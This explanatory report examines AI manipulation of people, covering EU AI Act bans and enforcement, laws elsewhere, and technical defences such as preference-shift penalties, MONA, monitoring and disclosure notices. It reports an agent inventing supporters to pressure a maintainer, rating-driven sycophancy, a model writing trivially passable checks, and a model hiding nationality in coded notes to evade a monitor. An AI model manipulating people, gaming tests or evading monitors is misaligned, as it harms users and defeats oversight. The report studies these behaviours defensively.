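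One example in the guidelines is a wellbeing chatbot that urges people to exercise without rest or water. If some users can be expected to follow this advice and suffer heart attacks, the ban applies even though the provider never intended the harm. A provider would probably point to its precautions, but since the GPT-4o update of April 2025, a developer could hardly argue that nobody could foresee that training on users' ratings might produce dangerous flattery. An authority that considered only the average user would miss a chatbot that targets a few susceptible people, like the one Williams and colleagues trained.

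Mythos 5, the agent that invented supporters, most clearly used a forbidden technique. The software maintainer refused its request, but the European Commission considers it enough that a technique is capable of distorting a decision and reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm can be to someone other than the person being manipulated, such as a person who later installs the software.

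It is less clear whether the Act would cover a test like the one where this happened, even if it took place in the EU rather than Britain. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A simulated exercise that reaches real people through an open internet connection does not clearly fall into either category. A company that used the same agent for ordinary work could not rely on the research exemption. A hobbyist might be exempt on other grounds, because the Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, unless the activity is criminal. That exemption could cover the operator of an agent like the one that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, but not the agent's provider.

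### The duty on makers of the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which developers can build into many different systems. If such a model poses a systemic risk, its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions,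 through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

This duty covers some of what Article 5 misses. Developers have to look for the danger before anyone is harmed, and a change in beliefs counts even if it leads to no particular decision. But they still choose many of their own tests and thresholds, as Google does for Gemini.

The duty also misses small models that someone has trained to persuade, such as Hackenburg and colleagues' version of Llama 3.1 8B. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion fragments, which gives

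6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

or about a fourteenth of the threshold. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but it would first have to know about them. Article 5 would still apply to a company that used such a model to manipulate people.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. EUbusiness notes that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers that break these rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

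The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, amended the AI Act. It left both bans on manipulation unchanged but changed who enforces them. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now has sole charge of most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The earlier text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* shows alongside the new one, let the Office supervise those company-built systems but not as sole authority, and did not mention the platforms. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems, including one that a pension provider built on another company's model.

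The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to explain and give access to its system, and require it to keep relevant data. These powers could matter in a manipulation case, because a platform's own experiments on its users are often the best evidence of how it affects them. The Office can also make a company's promises legally binding, impose fines, and add penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply.

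No authority appears to have announced a case under either ban on manipulation by early December 2026. The AI Office must publish its final decisions, but it has to notify only the company when it opens an investigation, so a case could be under way without the public knowing.

From 2 December 2026, the same amendment bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. An authority does not have to prove significant harm under these bans. A company breaks them if it supplies a system intended to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Testers can check whether a system produces such material by running it, because they can usually recognise a forbidden image. A similar ban on manipulation would be harder to enforce, because the same sentence can be honest advice to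 one person and manipulation of another.

### Laws in China, California and Chile

Some other laws regulate particular designs, which are easier to check than effects on a person's reasoning. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, providers may not set out to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them addicted. They must also remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and companion services may not obstruct people who want to leave. The last rule could cover the clingy replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, without anyone having to prove harm.

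California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. They must also remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law relies heavily on disclosure, which the research by Cheng and colleagues suggests is a weak safeguard.

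Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect mental integrity, particularly brain activity and the information that devices draw from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data its headset had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. Chile passed the amendment in response to technology that reads or alters brain activity directly. It is unclear whether a chatbot could violate someone's mental integrity using only words.

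### Proving that a system changed a decision

Suppose 10 per cent of customers move to the expensive fund without seeing any midnight stories, and 15 per cent do so after seeing them. If the stories never put anyone off moving, the share of moves they caused among the customers who saw them is

(15 − 10) / 15 = 1/3

A large experiment could establish this beyond reasonable doubt. But if nothing else distinguished Irene from the other customers who moved, there would be only a one-in-three chance that the stories had caused her decision. She could therefore lose a private lawsuit in which she had to show that the stories probably caused it.

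An authority enforcing Article 5 has an easier task, because it can show that the system is reasonably likely to cause harm without identifying which customers it changed. The authority still needs a basis for comparison. If the provider sent the stories to everyone, there would be no unaffected group, and the authority would have to rely on earlier records or commission an experiment.

Slow influence is harder to prove. In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time and that the ban applies however long the harm takes to appear. But the guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee, and someone who uses an assistant for five years may also change jobs, lose friends and use a dozen other apps. If three companies' assistants each influence a person slightly, it may be that none of them causes significant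 harm alone. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be no manipulated decision for an authority to examine.

More capable AI would make these problems worse. A very skilled manipulative system could leave people satisfied with their decisions, so that nobody complained. It might also behave well whenever an authority tested it. The guidelines give behaving well under testing as an example of a deceptive technique, but an authority could act only after detecting the deception.

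### Whether the ban should be wider

The EU could strengthen the law by banning manipulative techniques even when the harm is small. This would treat the process harm as wrong in itself, and authorities would no longer have to decide whether £900 a year is significant.

The main objection is that such a ban would also cover ordinary advertising and advice. Advertisers routinely appeal to emotion, and under a definition as broad as Klenk's, any system that chose messages by how many clicks they got could be illegal. The European Commission also gives examples of manipulative techniques that do good, such as fake phishing emails that teach staff to spot real ones. Companies unsure what counts as manipulation might make their chatbots too cautious to give useful advice about health or money.

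This objection is weaker for commercial decisions. EU consumer law already bans misleading and aggressive business practices without requiring significant harm, and advertising has continued. Irene's provider could therefore break consumer law even if her loss was too small for the AI Act's ban to apply.

Consumer law does not protect a voter, a software maintainer or someone whose chatbot turns them against a friend, because none of them is making a commercial decision. A wider ban would add the most protection in these cases. But it would also have to distinguish manipulation from political argument and personal advice, and a regulator that got this wrong could restrict free speech.

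## Proposals for building AI that does not steer people

Laws against manipulation mostly take effect after a system has reached the public, when its influence is hard to prove. Designers could act earlier, by building a system with no incentive to steer people or by forecasting its effects on them before release. Companies and regulators could also help people notice and resist influence. Some of these defences have worked in tests on current systems, but they would be much harder to maintain against a system that could also influence the people who rate its answers, audit its records and decide whether to keep it running.

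### Penalising changes in what people want

A recommender that plans ahead can do better at its objective by changing its users' tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to reduce this incentive. A company would use its records to learn how users' preferences change and to forecast how a new recommender would change them. It would then train the recommender with a penalty for departing from "safe shifts", which are changes the designers have decided to trust.

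Records do not show what users wanted, so the team trains a neural network to estimate users' preferences from what they saw and chose, and scores it on how well its estimates predict the next choice. Designers must assume a rule linking preferences to choices, such as that people are more likely to choose items that better match their tastes. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the network simulates a user's choice, adds it to the history and repeats the process.

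The proposal uses two "safe shifts". In the first, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the second, they change as they would if the user saw random recommendations, which approximates having no recommender.

Let *x*ₜ be the item a user chooses at time *t*, and let *r*(*u*) = *u* · *x*ₜ measure how well that item matches a set of preferences *u*. Write *u*ₜ for the user's actual preferences at that time, *u*₀ for their starting preferences, and *n*ₜ for the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. The recommender maximises the expected sum over time of

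*r*(*u*ₜ) + *a* × *r*(*u*₀) + *b* × *r*(*n*ₜ)

where *a* and *b* are weights. An ordinary recommender maximises only the first term. This one does best with items that suit users as they are, as they were, and as they would have become without it. The extra terms act as a penalty because the gap between *r*(*u*ₜ) and *r*(*u*₀), for example, measures how far the system has moved someone from where they started. Subtracting part of each gap from the first term gives the same formula after rescaling.

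Suppose Irene's video feed can show her gardening or market crashes. She initially rates gardening 3 and crashes 1, and random recommendations would leave those ratings unchanged. One recommender shows her crashes until she rates them 6, while another keeps showing her gardening, which she still rates 3. On the first term alone, the crash feed scores 6 and the gardening feed scores 3. With both weights set to 1, the crash feed scores 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 and the gardening feed scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.

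Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which meant that pushing users towards those tastes raised engagement. The table gives the average total match over a session.

| Recommender | Users as they are | Users as they were | Users without the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
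| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the planning recommender drove users towards one set of tastes and showed them items they would previously have disliked. The penalty largely stopped this, but it cut engagement by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28.

The gains are partly automatic, because the team judged the penalised recommenders on the same measures it had trained them to raise. Those recommenders also trained on the exact rules governing the simulated users' behaviour, which no company has for real people. The penalty still worked when the team used a model learned from records instead, but that model gave an unpenalised recommender a total of 7.17 across the three measures, when the true total was 3.36. It ranked the recommenders correctly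 but made the manipulative one look much less harmful than it was. A more capable recommender would probably find more of the changes that such a model misses, because the penalty would not apply to them.

### Which changes in a person are legitimate

Suppose the crash videos were instead a good course on how pensions work, and Irene's interest in it rose from 1 to 6. The numbers are the same, so the penalised recommender would again show her gardening. It cannot distinguish education from manipulation, because both make her interests different from what they would otherwise have been.

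Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that it may never be possible to determine which influence on people is acceptable from numbers alone. In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who rates the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a believer, who sincerely approves and rates each later exposure at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them reaches 0 after two exposures and 100 after three, so it gains by converting him if there are three or more.

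The paper compares eight answers to the question of which preferences a system should serve.

| Preferences the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making them easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person comes to approve of it |
| Those the person had at the start | The person may get stuck with views they would have outgrown |
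| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help them do better than that |
| Current ones, with all influence forbidden | The system can often do very little |
| Only those that matter for the next step | Clickbait still pays, because the distrust it causes comes later |
| One set that designers consider correct | Designers have to decide what other people should want |
| Every set the person might come to have | The system may act only where all of them agree |

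The last and most cautious answer allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person would be at least as satisfied as if the system had done nothing. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the system would have to leave him alone. The same rule might prevent a tutor or a therapy chatbot from ever starting.

Less obviously, serving a person's starting preferences can also make that person worse off. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

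Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, think these solutions are missing information about which preferences people want to have. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. A recommender that gradually gave the second person a taste for mushrooms would be helping them. Ashton and Franklin reject random recommendations as a standard for natural preference change because they don't show which changes the user would welcome.

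One proposal is that a recommender could ask before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also tell users what it thinks they like and let them disagree. But its proponents concede that a recommender could first change what users want their tastes to be, and then change the tastes themselves with the users' consent. Bob the believer, for example, would probably say that he wants to go on believing. A user's answers are therefore good evidence of what the user wants only if the system has not already shaped them.

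Another approach is to judge how a person's preferences changed instead of comparing the old ones with the new. If Irene signs up for an evening class on investing, she knows what it is for and can leave whenever she likes. The midnight stories changed her, but nobody told her what they were for. This test doesn't require anyone to decide which of her tastes is better. It works less well for slow changes, because a person who could once have reversed the change may no longer want to.

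Preventing people's values from changing can also be wrong. *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays, argues that AI must neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor block legitimate ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants which serve fixed or current preferences could keep whole societies holding values they would otherwise have abandoned. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a developer needs to know why someone's moral judgements changed. If the person thought harder, the AI should follow the new judgement, but if the answers vary at random, it should average out the variation.

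Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would permit change but limit its size and speed. Let *Δ*ₜ be the distance between a person's expected preferences with the AI and with some comparison at time *t*. The system must satisfy

*Δ*₀ + *Δ*₁ + … + *Δ*_T ≤ *B*, and *Δ*ₜ ≤ *δ* at every step

where *B* is a total budget for influence and *δ* is a speed limit. The comparison can vary with the purpose. For an educational system it could be a human tutor, so the pension course would pass if a tutor would have changed Irene about as much. The speed limit alone would not stop a patient manipulator, but the budget might, because it counts a change for as long as it lasts. With weekly measurements, a steady shift of 2 points would use up a budget of 100 in 50 weeks.

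Kanwal and Tran have not tested the idea, and they leave the limits, the comparison and the measure of distance for others to choose. Another of their rules, that a system must not increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences, may be easier to apply. Her provider could detect whether the midnight stories led Irene to overestimate the risk in her present fund by asking her to estimate it before and after the stories.

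### Giving a system no credit for changing people

A designer can also avoid ranking people's preferences by making sure the system gains nothing from altering them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent would push the person in. The paper's proposed agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did, so it expects to earn nothing from the short path and takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

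Training would reward a recommender built this way only for the clicks predicted from the tastes Irene would have had anyway. In a simulation with ten types of user, the method slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, and it did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Removing the incentive to change preferences therefore protects people only if the system's accidental effects are harmless. Carroll and colleagues' penalty would apply to accidental effects too, but also to welcome ones.

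Farquhar and colleagues discuss decoupled approval, in which the evaluator rates a different action from the one the system took. If the system's action wins the evaluator over, the inflated rating goes to the other action, so the system gains less from doing so. The method offers less protection once a system has changed the evaluator's general standards.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a separate Google DeepMind project, addresses plans that unfold over many steps. It trains a system on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful each step will be later. The system never learns from what actually happens later. In one test, a language model wrote checks for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write checks trivially easy to pass. With MONA, it wrote better checks and better programs.

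If the pension provider used this method, its system would gain nothing from frightening Irene tonight to make her easier to persuade tomorrow, unless the overseer approved of the plan. The method's weak point is the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it removes the incentive to control future rewards, but the system still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval for the present step, and they say the method cannot cure sycophancy. It also fails if approval depends on results, so a provider that chose its overseers by how much money customers moved could bring the original incentive back.

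The method may make a system less capable, because the system will not learn good strategies that its overseers cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's models. They developed it for systems far more capable than people, whose plans nobody could check by watching the systems act.

### Training against manipulation and monitoring for it

Developers can also train a model not to use manipulative techniques. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) first instructed GPT-4o to be factual and not to produce propaganda. When a user then asked for propaganda, a classifier still labelled 99 per cent of the resulting articles as propaganda. They then trained Llama 3.1 on pairs of articles making the same claim, one written as propaganda and one written plainly, to prefer the plain version. This significantly reduced the propaganda it wrote on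 request.

The study measured how the articles were written, not how they affected readers. Akbulut and colleagues' results for Gemini suggest that removing a technique may not remove the influence. Anyone who downloads an open model can also reverse the training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes mixed results from such training, and warns that rewarding a model for truthful answers can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect. Human raters would be a particularly weak safeguard against a very persuasive model, since it could learn to manipulate in ways they failed to recognise.

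Monitoring faces a similar problem. The audit of users' behaviour that George and colleagues propose needs a comparison group of people who have not been steered, and excuses like those of Mythos 5 can mislead a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues also show that training can teach a model to evade a monitor. Their model decided on loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for mentions of the applicant's nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to record the nationality in a hidden code.

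A monitor could instead read a model's internal state, the numbers it computes before it writes anything. Chiron's trait scores come from the same source. A monitor for manipulation would learn from examples produced by people or weaker models, so it could miss methods that neither had used. Developers would also have to avoid training the model to satisfy the monitor, because that might teach the model to hide what the monitor looks for. A simple program that reads numbers is harder to manipulate than a human auditor, but people still decide what to do when it raises an alarm, and a persuasive system could give them a reassuring explanation.

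### Telling people what the AI is for

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. This helps people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person, but it seems to do little to make AI messages less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and believing that an AI rather than a human expert had written them made no significant difference.

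Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a more informative notice. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, using the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim.

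| Notice | Shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group said they had talked to one, and nearly 30 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The instructions contained new information, and people who read them argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but were not significantly angrier. They also kept chatting slightly longer than the group with no notice, so their smaller shift was not due to leaving early.

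This is the strongest evidence here for a defence that a regulator could require now, though half of the effect remained. People may also start to ignore such notices once they see them every day. The notice revealed the aim, the method and the order to conceal, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. Nor does it show that people became better at judging evidence. They may have discounted sound and unsound claims alike, which would be a drawback when a health service uses a chatbot to give accurate advice.

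A notice is reliable only if the company that writes it is honest, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Even an honest company could not disclose an aim it did not know about. The third pension system had a stated target, but a chatbot that learned to flatter from users' ratings has no instruction to flatter that a company could disclose. Mythos 5 had no instruction to influence the maintainer either. Disclosure therefore works much better against people who use AI to persuade than against a system that develops its own reasons to persuade.

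### Data limits, advisers and practice in resisting

Limiting the personal data a system holds would barely reduce its average persuasiveness today, since personalisation added less than half a point in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Such limits could do more to protect people who are easy to exploit. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained identified such people from background details in the conversation, so a useful limit would have to cover the data a chatbot stores as well as the data a company buys. Even then, a very capable system might infer the missing information from a few messages. Slowing a chatbot to human speed would also be less effective if the chatbot were more capable.

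An independent adviser could supply the information that an honest notice would contain. If Irene asked one about the midnight stories, it could point out that the new fund would cost her £900 more a year. It would only need to ask who gains, without having to prove manipulation. To be independent, it should come from a different developer, earn nothing from her choice, and learn from something other than her approval, or it may flatter her. It would be less useful against a system whose aims don't visibly benefit anyone.

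The International AI Safety Report finds only limited evidence that education about AI protects people from manipulation. It also cites research in which people who knew a lot about AI, or used it often, were just as likely to be deceived as others. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did resist, but they had been warned about a particular conversation. General education about AI would have to help people when they are making a decision and nobody has warned them.

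Fixed habits may be more reliable than alertness because they don't require a person to recognise manipulation. Irene could make it a rule to wait until at least the next day, and to talk to her daughter, before moving her pension. A company could require two people to approve an AI agent's requests, one of whom has no contact with the agent. A system that influenced someone for months might persuade them to drop such a rule, so it is safer if changing the rule also requires a delay and a second person.

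### What has to be in place first

Some of these defences depend on information that widespread use of AI destroys. Others can wait, such as requiring a new notice or providing an adviser. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing recommenders have already shaped the users in a company's records. They tried to work backwards to each user's original preferences and simulate a different history, but this was less accurate than forecasting ahead. A platform could get better evidence by keeping a randomly chosen group of new users on a simple feed from the day they join, but it could not form such a group once everyone has had an AI companion since childhood.

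Developers also need to choose a safe training objective before a system becomes very persuasive. Farquhar and colleagues note that removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour, because a model may have acquired a character that pursues the same ends. If a system had already learned to influence people, it might have influenced the evaluators deciding whether to retrain it. Records of what the system showed people, outside access to those records, and the power to switch it off without its cooperation would need to exist before that happens.

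Companies may not adopt such a penalty voluntarily, as the 30 per cent loss of engagement in Carroll and colleagues' simulation suggests. A platform that adopted it alone could lose users' time to rivals, so a rule would have to apply to every platform. Legislators would find it easier to agree on that rule before the companies have AI that is better than people at lobbying against it.
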